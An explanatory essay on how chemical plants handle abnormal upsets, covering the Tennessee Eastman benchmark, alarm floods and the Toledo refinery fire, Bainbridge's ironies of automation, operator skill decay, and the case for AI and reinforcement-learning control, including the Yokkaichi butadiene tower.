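# Operator judgment in unusual plant upsets and the limits of automated troubleshooting

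## How a plant is controlled, and what operators do in an upset

Oil refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations run continuously, and automatic controllers hold their temperatures, pressures, levels and flows close to chosen values. A small crew supervises the plant, makes routine adjustments, and steps in when the plant departs from normal operation in a way the controllers do not correct. Engineers call such a departure an upset, an "abnormal situation" or an "off-nominal event". Few upsets end in fire or explosion. More common results are spoiled product, late deliveries and damaged equipment. *Managing Abnormal Situations II*, by Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues, estimates that failures to control upsets cost the petrochemical industry at least $20 billion a year. This estimate is at most a guide to the order of magnitude, because it dates from the mid-1990s and comes from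 a consortium that Honeywell, a maker of control systems, led with the large oil companies to develop remedies.

Specialists disagree about how much of the crew's work software can take over during an upset, and about how this affects the crew's judgment. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what can keep a disturbance from leading to a shutdown.

### The Tennessee Eastman plant

*A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) describes a computer model of an industrial chemical process. Control engineers call it the Tennessee Eastman process, after the company it came from, and have tested control and diagnosis methods on it for more than thirty years. In the model, gases A, C and D react to form a liquid product, G, while A, C and E form a second, H. Both reactions give off heat.

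The plant has five main units. Gas reacts in the reactor, a condenser cools what comes out, and a separator divides the liquid from the remaining vapour. A compressor returns most of that vapour to the reactor, and a stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid product. A purge valve bleeds off part of the recycled gas, because one feed carries an inert gas, B, which would otherwise accumulate.

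Operators and controllers can adjust 12 things. *Self-optimizing Control of a Large-scale Plant* (Larsson, Skogestad and Hestetun) lists them as four feeds, seven other flows (among them the purge, the steam and two cooling-water supplies) and the speed of the reactor's stirrer. There are 41 measurements, of which 22 are continuous readings of pressure, temperature, level and flow, according to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026). The other 19 come from composition analysers that sample the pipes' contents every 6 to 15 minutes and report the results after a delay.

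Without control, the simulated plant soon leaves its permitted range and shuts down. Alhazmi (2026) gives the shutdown limits in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, which used the plant to test reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering). The plant shuts down if reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, reactor temperature reaches 175 °C, or the level in any of three vessels goes too high or too low. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists normal reactor pressure as 2,705 kPa, about a tenth below the shutdown limit. There is a financial reason to run closer to that limit, since Larsson and colleagues note that the cheapest way to run the plant is to hold reactor pressure at the highest value its operating constraints allow.

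### From feedback loops to trips

The lowest layer of control consists of feedback loops. Each loop compares one measurement with its target, or setpoint, and moves one valve to close the gap. The usual rule is proportional-integral control:

valve position = K × (e + (1/T) × ∫ e dt)

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and K and T are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term reacts to the present gap. The second adds up past gaps, so the valve keeps moving until the gap is zero. A widely used scheme for the Tennessee Eastman plant has nineteen such loops, according to *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed*. Engineers tune them for one normal operating mode, assuming that the sensors read correctly, that each valve has room to move, and that moving it has roughly the same effect as when the loop was tuned.

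Many plants put model-based optimising control above the loops. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. Real-time optimisation calculates the most profitable operating point. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model to forecast how the plant will respond, and steers towards that point by sending instructions to the loops, which carry them out within seconds. This layer can respect many limits at once, but only while its model stays valid, as Alhazmi points out. If a heat exchanger has fouled badly, the optimiser is still calculating for the plant as it was before the fouling.

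The design envelope is the range of conditions within which all this works. Near its edge, alarms begin to sound. An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit that designers set inside the shutdown limit, but it corrects nothing by itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. To follow that advice, a designer has to work out beforehand what the reading will mean.

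Operators are the next layer of control. Bullemer and colleagues describe a typical shift team as a leader, one console operator who runs the process from the screens, and two to five field operators who work among the equipment. The field operators check whether instruments are reading correctly, notice odd smells and noises, and do by hand what the control system cannot, such as dealing with a stuck valve. Engineers and maintenance staff are close by during the day, but at night the team is nearly alone, and the leader phones for help if there is time. Plants rely on operators because they are not limited to a fixed set of responses, but their performance is not guaranteed.

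The last layer is the trip, an automatic shutdown that begins when a measurement passes a safety limit. Separate equipment carries it out, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it. Its designers must identify the dangerous condition in advance and be right that shutting down leaves the plant in a safe state, but they do not need to know the cause. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) point out in *OperAItor* that neither the basic controls nor the trips necessarily determine which corrective action suits a given fault. Operators normally make that choice.

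### One disturbance, followed upwards

Suppose the ratio of A to C in the mixed feed shifts. The two main reactions consume A and C in equal amounts, so the shift leaves some of one gas unreacted. This surplus circulates with the recycled vapour and builds up.

Early in an upset the readings change little, because the control loops move valves to bring flows, levels and temperatures back as they begin to drift. The better the loops work, the less the controlled quantities change, and *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed* warns that a chart of those quantities may wrongly indicate that all is well. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes "back-to-control" faults, in which the measurements return to their normal region while certain valves or other inputs stay outside theirs. An operator who checks only temperatures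 and pressures will see nothing wrong, though a valve that is ten per cent further open than last week would be a clue.

Eventually pressure rises anyway. In one of Alhazmi's simulated runs, with only the basic loops in service, the reactor-pressure alarm sounded 2.9 hours into the run and the plant tripped at about six hours, which left roughly three hours to act. The alarm indicated only a high pressure reading, which poor condenser cooling or a faulty sensor could also produce. Cutting production would give the operator more time whatever the cause. Restoring the balance between A and C would fix the problem, but an operator has little reason to try that before suspecting the feed.

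### Why a trip is safe but costly

The trip at 3,000 kPa protects the reactor from overpressure even if nobody understands what went wrong, but the plant loses production. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a plant making about four tonnes of acetone an hour in twenty fault scenarios. With no intervention, the plant stopped in eighteen of them, and losses totaled $399,000 under the prices they assumed, or about $20,000 a scenario. A full-size refinery unit would presumably lose much more.

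Stopping also exposes the plant to the hazards of restarting. According to a digest from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, process safety incidents are five times as frequent during startup as in normal operation. That ratio is based on loss records published in 1992. The CSB also cites a 2010 study that attributed half of all process safety incidents in refining to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

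The layers described above explain much of this. During a startup, many activities go on at once, and people run many of the automatic systems by hand, as the CSB observed in its advice to plants restarting after Hurricane Harvey. The plant is also outside the operating range for which engineers tuned the control loops. After an emergency stop, valve positions and equipment condition can differ from those after a planned shutdown, so the plant may not be in the state its operators expect. For that reason, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) calls for a broader readiness review than the usual check before startup.

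A stopped plant is not always safe either. At First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks, and staff believed it was isolated. Steam leaking through closed valves kept heating 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside until the chemical decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

### Routine disturbances, foreseen upsets and unforeseen upsets

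A routine disturbance is one that the loops absorb. If the reactor's cooling water arrives warmer than usual, the temperature loop opens the valve further and no other action is needed. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses this case as an example of a disturbance that leaves the plant's underlying behaviour unchanged.

A foreseen upset is one that the loops can't correct but that designers have prepared for with a procedure, an automatic response or a diagnostic model trained on that fault. The feed-composition change is an example. The published control scheme for the Tennessee Eastman plant includes extra loops that correct the balance of reactants and others that cut production as the plant nears a limit. Alhazmi had switched off both sets in the run that tripped. With them on, the plant kept running through the same disturbance.

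An unforeseen upset is one that nobody has specifically prepared for, even if someone could have imagined it. It is often a combination of faults, each familiar by itself. Such an upset preceded the fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. Water began to accumulate in the naphtha units almost 24 hours before the fire. Trouble spread to several other units, vessels overfilled, and naphtha, a light flammable liquid, overflowed into the fuel gas system. The operators had no procedure for dealing with liquid in the drum where it collected, according to a summary of the CSB's findings by the industrial hygiene association AIHA (2024). Two employees released the drum's contents to the ground, and the vapour ignited.

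Whether the basic control loops can handle a fault depends on the state of the plant. In Alhazmi's simulations, they kept the plant within its limits after a loss of feed at normal production, but the same kind of fault at maximum production ended in a trip. Someone had to program each of the simulator's faults, so it can produce upsets that are new to a particular diagnostic model but is unlikely to produce ones that nobody anticipated.

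The Toledo upset also produced an alarm flood, which occurs when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The CSB puts the threshold at about ten alarms in ten minutes. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* reports 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, an average of about five times that threshold. The worst ten minutes brought 281, or one every two seconds. The CSB found that the flood contributed to delays and errors in the response. Because the units of a plant share material and heat, one cause can push dozens of measurements past their separate limits, so a flood doesn't necessarily mean hundreds of faults. The rule that each alarm should have its own defined response is of little help during a flood.

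### Working out what is happening, and deciding what to do

Bullemer and colleagues divide an intervention into three stages: orienting, in which the crew notices the disturbance; evaluating, in which it forms hypotheses about the cause; and acting. In well-rehearsed cases, the evaluating stage can seem to disappear. In harder cases, the stages repeat, because an operator may move a valve partly to test a hypothesis.

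Operators use two kinds of thinking in an upset, and either can fail without the other. One is situation assessment, which means building an explanation of what the plant is doing and why. It is broader than diagnosis, which names a specific fault, such as "Valve 32 is stuck at 24 per cent open." Early in an upset, operators may be able to establish only that "product quality from the second tower has been falling for an hour," but that is already useful.

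Response planning means deciding what to do, given that explanation. The right action depends on which equipment is still available, what the procedures permit and how the action will affect units downstream. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that someone who has identified the fault correctly may still choose an action that hastens the trip. In four of their twenty scenarios, all involving loss of cooling to a condenser, no single action they evaluated would have kept the plant running, even if the operator had known the cause.

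### The aids that operators have

Decision support is software that detects a problem, identifies its likely cause or recommends an action, but leaves the action to the operator. The simplest kind, alarm ranking, sorts or groups alarms so that the urgent ones stand out. This helps in an alarm flood if whoever set the priorities anticipated a similar situation.

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal running. In the version that Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested on the Tennessee Eastman plant, a neural network learns from fault-free data to reproduce the sensor readings. The software then averages the squared differences between the actual and reproduced values and treats a large average as a sign of trouble. Since the training needs no examples of faults, the method can react to a fault nobody has recorded, but it does not identify the fault. A legitimate change in operating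 conditions can also set off false alarms, while a definition of "normal" wide enough to include every condition lets moderate faults go undetected.

Fault classifiers also name a cause. They learn from labelled examples, such as the standard Tennessee Eastman data, which include twenty faults. Among these are sudden changes in the feeds, a slow drift in the reaction, sticking valves and five disturbances whose nature the benchmark does not disclose. Many of these classifiers are closed-set, meaning they must assign every case to one of the faults they were trained on, even if none of them fits.

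On-screen procedures guide the crew through checks and actions step by step. The most developed form is the nuclear control room's emergency operating procedure, a written sequence that the crew must follow.

The newest aids are language-model assistants, which draw on plant documents as well as live data. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes a recovery action and a separate program checks it against the plant's rules or a simulation. If the program rejects the proposal, it sends it back to the model with the reason. If an action that passes the check takes effect without an operator's approval, the system goes beyond decision support to a higher degree of automation, meaning that it does more of the noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting itself.

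In the 1990s the Honeywell consortium was already designing a system to support operators in this way by estimating the state of the plant, setting goals and planning a response. Its engineers recognized that rules drawn from experts' knowledge are fast but "cannot handle situations that were not explicitly anticipated". They saw that methods based on a model of the plant cope better with new situations but are hard to build, because most chemical processes are one of a kind.

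### Where the positions divide

Some specialists would keep operators practised enough to manage upsets themselves, and others would automate the response to upsets as well. Others take positions in between, with some preferring to prepare more responses in advance and some preferring to build displays that help people reason. Much of the disagreement is about which faults machines can diagnose. If they can diagnose only the faults covered by their training data or rule book, they will be of little help in unfamiliar upsets, when a crew most needs it. If reasoning models can work out an unfamiliar fault from general knowledge and a description of the plant, the case for automation becomes much stronger.

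How well operators handle upsets is just as disputed. The machine's failures, often cited in defence of the operator's role, support it only if operators do better in the same upsets, under the same alarm floods and at four in the morning. Their performance may also depend on the diagnostic aids they use. An operator who receives a ready-made diagnosis every day gets less practice at making one, and skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of use, could leave the crew weaker when the aid is wrong. The size of that effect, and whether training can offset it, need to be measured.

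The hardest disagreement is about upsets for which no procedure, trained model or remembered case provides an answer. A person or an automated system must then devise a new response while the pressure is still rising, and it is far from clear that skill at diagnosis is enough for that.

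## The case for keeping operators skilled

Some specialists hold that operators must stay practised enough to manage an upset themselves, however much of the daily work automation does. The classic statement of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people would expect. Companies automate plants partly to depend less on operators, but she argued that they may end up depending on them more.

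### How automation leaves operators unprepared

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate every task whose steps he or she can write down in advance. Operators keep what Bainbridge called "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks may have little else in common, and Bainbridge warned that designers may give little thought to supporting the people who do them. For example, a plant might run and shut down automatically while operators handle startups and abnormal conditions by hand.

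To take over in an upset, operators need manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date understanding of the plant's condition. They get all three from running the plant, and automation now does most of that.

When experienced operators manually move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output gets there quickly and smoothly, whereas under inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. The skill is in judging how far to move a valve and when, and Bainbridge thought this kind of refinement was especially likely to fade without use. An operator who has lost it must make a change, wait for the result and correct it, which adds work during an upset. Diagnosis also gets harder, because a swinging temperature may come from the fault or from the operator's adjustments.

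Operators need to know the process well to work out a strategy for a situation that nobody has met before. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge compared the knowledge of an operator who only watches to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. She also doubted that classroom teaching could replace experience, because she thought people acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing whether it worked.

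Besides readings, an operator's picture of the plant includes predictions and decisions that the operator expects to need, such as that a vessel will require attention in twenty minutes because the feed has just gone up. This picture takes time to build, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching has to start building it when the alarm sounds. That delay could use up all the time available in a fast upset, though it would matter little in Alhazmi's simulated upset, which had about three hours between alarm and trip.

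When a person has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, and controlling it will take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. If her premises are right, automation leaves the operator less skilled and suddenly very busy. She expected the effect to appear slowly, because the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills".

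Macroresilience's blog post *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) extends the argument to what happens after those people leave. According to the post, companies treat each failure as human error and respond with more automation, which leaves operators with even less practice. By then the company can't simply go back, because second-generation operators have never used the older tools and would do worse with them. If this is correct, comparing the current crew with a new automatic system will tend to favour the automatic system, even where a crew that had stayed in practice would have outperformed both.

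### Hidden faults and the problem of checking a computer

Bainbridge thought operators could not simply watch the plant carefully while automation ran it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants required operators to log readings by hand to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

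Automatic control can also hide a fault, because the loops keep readings on target while a valve moves further from its usual position. Bainbridge worried that the trend may not show until it is beyond control. Once a cooling-water valve is fully open, for example, the loop can do no more, the temperature climbs, and the operator takes over a plant with no cooling in reserve. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual movements and to fail obviously. Software can do that, so the risk of hidden faults is as much a reason for better fault detection as for practised operators.

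Bainbridge's other objection is that an operator who must monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because it considered human judgment inadequate for those decisions, so if the operator and computer disagree, it is unclear why the operator should prevail.

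That may be too strong, since it is often easier to see that a plan is bad than to devise a good one. The language-model design by Vyas, Gill and colleagues relies on this, although a separate program does the checking. Where a person has to check, Bainbridge advised that the computer should reach its decisions by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if other methods would be technically more efficient.

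She had similar doubts about software that only gives advice. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who has worked out the sequence of actions, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". On this view, decision support carries some of the same risk as full automation. Researchers have since tested this idea in experiments with diagnostic aids.

### The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium

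The oil and chemical companies came to the same problem through alarms. Digital control systems had made alarms easy to add, and by about 1990 they were beginning to overwhelm operators, according to *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007), by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium. Honeywell had brought together a group of its customers to deal with this. In October 1989, explosions and fires at a polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and injured 314. The ASM Consortium's *Improve safety and performance* (2014) credits the accident with turning the group's attention from alarms to the causes of incidents in general. The group also coined the term "abnormal situation". In 1993 Honeywell and four of the companies sent a team to study plants, and the consortium was formed in 1994.

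*Managing Human Reliability* (2015), a later account of the Consortium's origins, cites Bainbridge and links the problem the Consortium was founded to address with the "paradox of automation". In *A Training Perspective on Abnormal Situation Management*, Bullemer and Nimmo described the paradox as operators facing "increasingly complex decisions in managing abnormal situations" as automation becomes more sophisticated. Bainbridge stressed lost practice, while the Consortium's researchers put much of the blame on training and control-room displays that had not kept up with the automation.

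Cochran and Bullemer expected the need for operators to last. They wrote in *Abnormal Situation Management* that better sensors and controls "have not eliminated abnormal situations and will not in the future", and upsets such as the one at Toledo in 2022 have so far supported that forecast. In Cochran and Bullemer's experience, operators usually cope well with a known problem, such as a failed pump. They have more difficulty when they know that something is wrong but have not diagnosed it, and the most difficulty when they have noticed nothing, as with camouflaged faults.

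Operators at the plants visited got little practice at the harder cases. Training was strongest for new field operators, weaker for console operators, and slight or absent for shift supervisors. Plants commonly offered no formal refresher training. Most teaching was by apprenticeship, which covers a rare upset only if it occurs during the apprenticeship. At plants that rotated people through jobs, someone might work at the console only once every four to six weeks. Individual screens had replaced large wall panels, and Bullemer and Nimmo thought crew members were learning less from one another as a result.

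The team's incident figures support this position less strongly than its conclusions do. In the 1992 incident reports from six sites, people and their working conditions accounted for 42 per cent of initiating causes, equipment for 36 per cent and the process itself for 22 per cent. Within the first group, the most common explanation was a missing or inadequate procedure, at 27 per cent, while failure to recognise a problem accounted for only 6 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures are a better argument for writing procedures than for practising diagnosis. However, the reports may understate the part people played, because staff at some sites were reluctant to name people as a cause. Operators also told the team that noticing and evaluating a problem was harder than acting on it, although most of the recorded failures were failures of action. A wrong valve movement is probably easier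 to report than the mistaken idea behind it. The figures also do not compare more automated plants with less automated ones, so they cannot show that automation was to blame.

Besides arguing for practice, the Consortium was designing decision-support software. Cochran and Bullemer thought changing how plants work would be harder than building the software. They put the petrochemical industry's losses from upsets at about $10 billion a year, while other Consortium papers gave $20 billion.

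### Retiring experts and AI assistants

Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators is now a common theme in the trade press. Gavin Halse, a chemical engineer who wrote about AI for instrumentation.co.za in 2026, recalls that young engineers used to learn beside operators who knew their plants intimately. Many of those operators have retired, and Halse describes plants with fewer people, less experience and more pressure to produce. Kriti Sharma, who runs an industrial-software business, also cites rapid retirement in *AI will infiltrate the industrial workforce in 2026* (Sharma, 2026), and urges companies to use AI to train the next generation instead of replacing it.

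The same shortage can support the opposite conclusion. Control Global's *Industry shifts from automation to reasoning* argues that plants need AI systems that form hypotheses, weigh evidence and recommend action because they are losing senior engineers. As experienced staff retire, the remaining skill becomes more valuable but also harder to maintain, because fewer people can teach it.

Oil & Gas IQ's *The Fragility Trap* distinguishes automating effort from automating interpretation. A motorised valve saves an operator a walk, but an AI assistant that picks out the important alarms, explains them and proposes the next step does the thinking that used to keep the operator's knowledge fresh. According to the article, expertise then survives on paper but "is practiced less", and the next generation "learns the procedure, but not always the system". The article illustrates this with three incidents: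 the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a ship that nearly ran aground while navigating by a false GPS position, and the loss of Air France flight 447 after its autopilot disengaged. In each, people misread a situation under pressure, but the incidents don't show that the same people would have read it correctly with less automation. The Deepwater Horizon crew's error is especially hard to blame on automation, because they explained away conflicting results from a pressure test.

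Halse worries about "cognitive surrender", in which engineers and experienced operators under time pressure accept a fluent, polished answer without thinking it through. Halse still recommends the tools, provided that engineers take responsibility for the recommendation and ask the assistant to list its assumptions and weaknesses, which takes perhaps another 30 seconds. This is reasonable advice for a design office, but it is harder to follow in an upset like the one at Toledo, where about fourteen new alarms arrived every 30 seconds during the worst ten minutes.

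David Strobhar, a consultant on operator performance, gives a different reason for needing people. In Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities*, Strobhar accepts that machines will take over most of the physical and sensory work, but argues that when a unit nears a limit, someone still has to decide whether to carry on, cut production or shut down. AI can report how similar cases turned out, but Strobhar argues that whether to carry on is a value judgment, which facts about the past can't settle. Operators therefore have to be able to say "I don't think this is a good idea." But a company can make many such judgments beforehand, as it already does when it sets a trip limit or the prices an optimiser uses. Strobhar's argument is stronger for an unforeseen upset, where nobody at the company may have considered the choice.

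New reactor designs have made the issue a practical one in the nuclear industry. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expect operators of these reactors to do little by hand in routine running and to lose cues such as vibration and sound. They describe long quiet periods followed by sudden heavy demands, a pattern already seen in existing plants. The Commission's new licensing rule separates plants that can deal with accidents without operator action from plants that need it. Bainbridge's argument has little relevance to the first group if their designers are right. It applies most clearly to a highly autonomous plant whose owner still expects operators to step in when something unanticipated happens.

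### Premises that could turn out false

Three of the premises are claims about fact, and the argument weakens if any of them fails.

The case for keeping operators skilled rests partly on the premise that designers cannot specify some upsets in advance. The twenty standard Tennessee Eastman faults can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before considering timing or severity, and a real plant has far more than twenty things that can fail. But designers do not always need to list causes. A high-pressure trip works whatever raised the pressure, and an automatic cut in production might do the same for many upsets at lower cost. How much remains for operators depends on how often such general responses are good enough. Even without this premise, Bainbridge had reason to expect people to stay involved, because some tasks are too expensive to automate for the value of the product and the public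 may not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge.

In 1983, it was reasonable to assume that a machine needs a specification. A fault classifier needs less, since nobody writes its rules, but someone still has to supply examples of each fault. A reasoning model might need neither rules nor examples for the fault it is diagnosing. If so, far less work would fall to operators by default, and their lack of practice would matter less.

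The claim that unused skill fades is plausible, but Bainbridge offered little evidence for it. The studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show that practice builds skill, not that experts lose it through disuse. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports early signs of such a loss among physicians and software engineers who rely on AI. For plant operators, how fast skill fades matters as much as whether it does, because a skill that lasts five years without use needs much less upkeep than one that lasts three months.

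### Manual operation, simulators and staffing

Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where stopping the plant is simple and cheap. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her recommendations for operators concern slower upsets in plants that are costly or difficult to stop, as many refineries are.

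Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She foresaw that some readers would find the idea laughable. They might object on economic grounds, because a plant earns most when it runs close to its limits and a person controlling it by hand would probably need a wider margin. Handing over one loop at a time would cost less, but it would give operators more practice in handling valves than in diagnosing faults. Operators may welcome the work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

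The alternative is simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions, and a dynamic one to learn to recognise faults from changes over time. No simulator can include a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, partly by presenting trainees with rare events known only to the trainer. She thought procedures alone would not be enough, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions "and then put them in the system to provide intelligence". Bullemer and Nimmo added that crews should practise realistic upsets together, with the interval between sessions suited to each person. Morrow and Hughes Green likewise call regular training, realistic simulation and practice scenarios essential.

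Even a well-practised operator can have too much to do. Bullemer and Nimmo list "too few people" among the things that impair every stage of an intervention, and Morrow and Hughes Green warn that lean staffing can strain coordination and an organisation's knowledge of its own plant. Staffing for rare events means paying for people the plant does not need on most shifts. It can also leave each operator with less practice, because a larger crew shares the same small number of real upsets. Extra staff would therefore need extra simulator time.

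The cost of training is likely to be hardest to defend at the best plants. Alarms there are rare, so the company has to pay for practice that operators at other plants get on the job. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Managers at these plants will also have the fewest recent incidents to cite when they ask for the money.

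## The case for automating upsets as well

A company that finds this training hard to pay for could spend the money on automating the response to upsets instead. People who favour doing so only have to show that an automatic system, with the trip still in place as a backup, would do better than the crew actually on shift. That can be true even if operators are good at their jobs and machines sometimes fail.

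That crew may be at the end of a long night, or facing an alarm flood like the one at Toledo. Even on a quiet shift, the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited suggest that people will be slow to notice the first signs of trouble. Skill also varies among operators. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says that software which suggests settings removes these differences, and that ending round-the-clock manual control prevents errors. Yokogawa sells such software and gives no error counts, so its claims are a reason to expect an improvement but don't measure one.

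Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, wrote in Power Magazine that experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on their expertise. Honeywell (2026) concludes that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. If many plants will soon lack a well-practised crew whether or not they automate, automation should not be judged against such a crew.

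The last part of the argument is that a skill is worth keeping only while it is useful. Few plants ask operators to practise holding a tank level by hand, because a feedback loop does it better. The same could happen with diagnosis, even if operators become much worse at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practised crew would rescue 70 upsets out of 100. An automatic system rescues 80 and leaves the other 20 to an out-of-practice crew, which rescues only four, for a total of 84. The practised crew might have rescued ten of those 20, so the lost skill means six fewer rescues, but the system rescues 20 more of the other 80 than that crew would have.

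This arithmetic assumes that the system detects when it cannot handle an upset and hands over in time. It also counts all upsets as equal. If the 20 hard cases include the one that ends in a fire, fourteen extra rescues elsewhere may not make up for it.

### A machine that needs no list of faults

Proponents of reasoning models now claim that Bainbridge's boundary, between the tasks designers can specify and the tasks they leave to operators, no longer matters. These models have learned from a vast amount of text, including chemistry and engineering, before anyone connects them to a plant. Given a description of the equipment and the current readings, a model can propose causes, predict how each would affect the readings, and compare those predictions with what the instruments show.

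The rising reactor pressure in the Tennessee Eastman plant could have several causes, each with different signs. Poor condenser cooling should also raise the separator temperature, a faulty sensor should leave pressure readings in neighbouring vessels unchanged, and a surplus of one reactant should appear in the purge gas analysis. A model that makes these comparisons correctly could trace the problem to the feed without having seen a labelled example of that fault. In principle, it could diagnose a combination of faults in the same way, then read the procedures and choose a response. If it can do this reliably, an upset no longer has to be left to a person just because nobody specified it in advance.

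General knowledge may not be enough, however. Monte Zweben, chief executive of ControlRooms, which sells AI troubleshooting software, says in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* that general-purpose agents fail because they lack "real-time process context". His company sells that context, but the point is plausible because a model can't reason about a valve that its plant description omits. Koch worries instead that software may give a slightly different answer each time. That does little harm in drafting a report, but Koch considers it a risk in a process plant.

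A separate program can check each proposed action, as in the design by Vyas, Gill and colleagues. But someone has to write the rules or build the simulation that the checker uses, and those may not cover the upset either. A later section describes Alhazmi's experiments, which test how well reasoning models diagnose and respond to upsets in practice.

### A butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

The best-documented deployment uses a different technique, reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually favours those whose results score well. Since 2022, a program trained this way has controlled a distillation tower at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

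The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. They were trying to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam. Feedback loops and model-based control had not achieved both, partly because rain or snow could suddenly change the outside temperature.

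Yokogawa and the plant's engineers gave the software control in stages. They first built a simulator of the plant and trained the model on it. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, stressed in Yokogawa (2023) that much depends on how the designers define the score, and that they should build knowledge of process control into it. The engineers compared the model's choices with past operating data, including data from periods with problems, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. The engineers retrained the model when they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy saving. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, before the model began to move the valves itself.

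Even then, fixed rules limited what the model could do. The plant's alarms stayed in service, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the model off and go back to ordinary control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

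In its first continuous run, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model controlled the tower for 840 hours with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Over about a year, it controlled the tower through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and used 40 per cent less steam than operators had under manual control. Sakura reports that the model has been in routine use for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, without causing problems. These results are from a working plant, but the two companies involved reported all of them.

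Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* includes interviews with plant staff about the 35-day run, during which operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now say that they are comfortable with the AI, that they can learn from watching it, and that it can move both valves at once, which a person cannot. This supports the claim that a machine can find better ways to run a process. But the calls also suggest that an operator may be unable to tell a good move from a mistaken one, and may not have time to consult a colleague during a fast upset.

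The tower is a case of routine control, and arguably also of handling mild, foreseen upsets, since Yokogawa says that experienced operators at many plants halt the automatic controls and take over when there is a sudden downpour. Yokogawa claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The companies' accounts describe no equipment failure or unforeseen upset in which the model stayed in control.

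### Fadhili and Ruwais

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has installed the same algorithm on a larger scale at its Fadhili gas plant. Several coordinated agents control the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. There, a liquid containing amines absorbs the acidic gases, and steam then drives them out of the liquid so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa (2025) describes a three-phase rollout, again starting with a simulator, and says the agents use the safety functions of the plant's existing control system.

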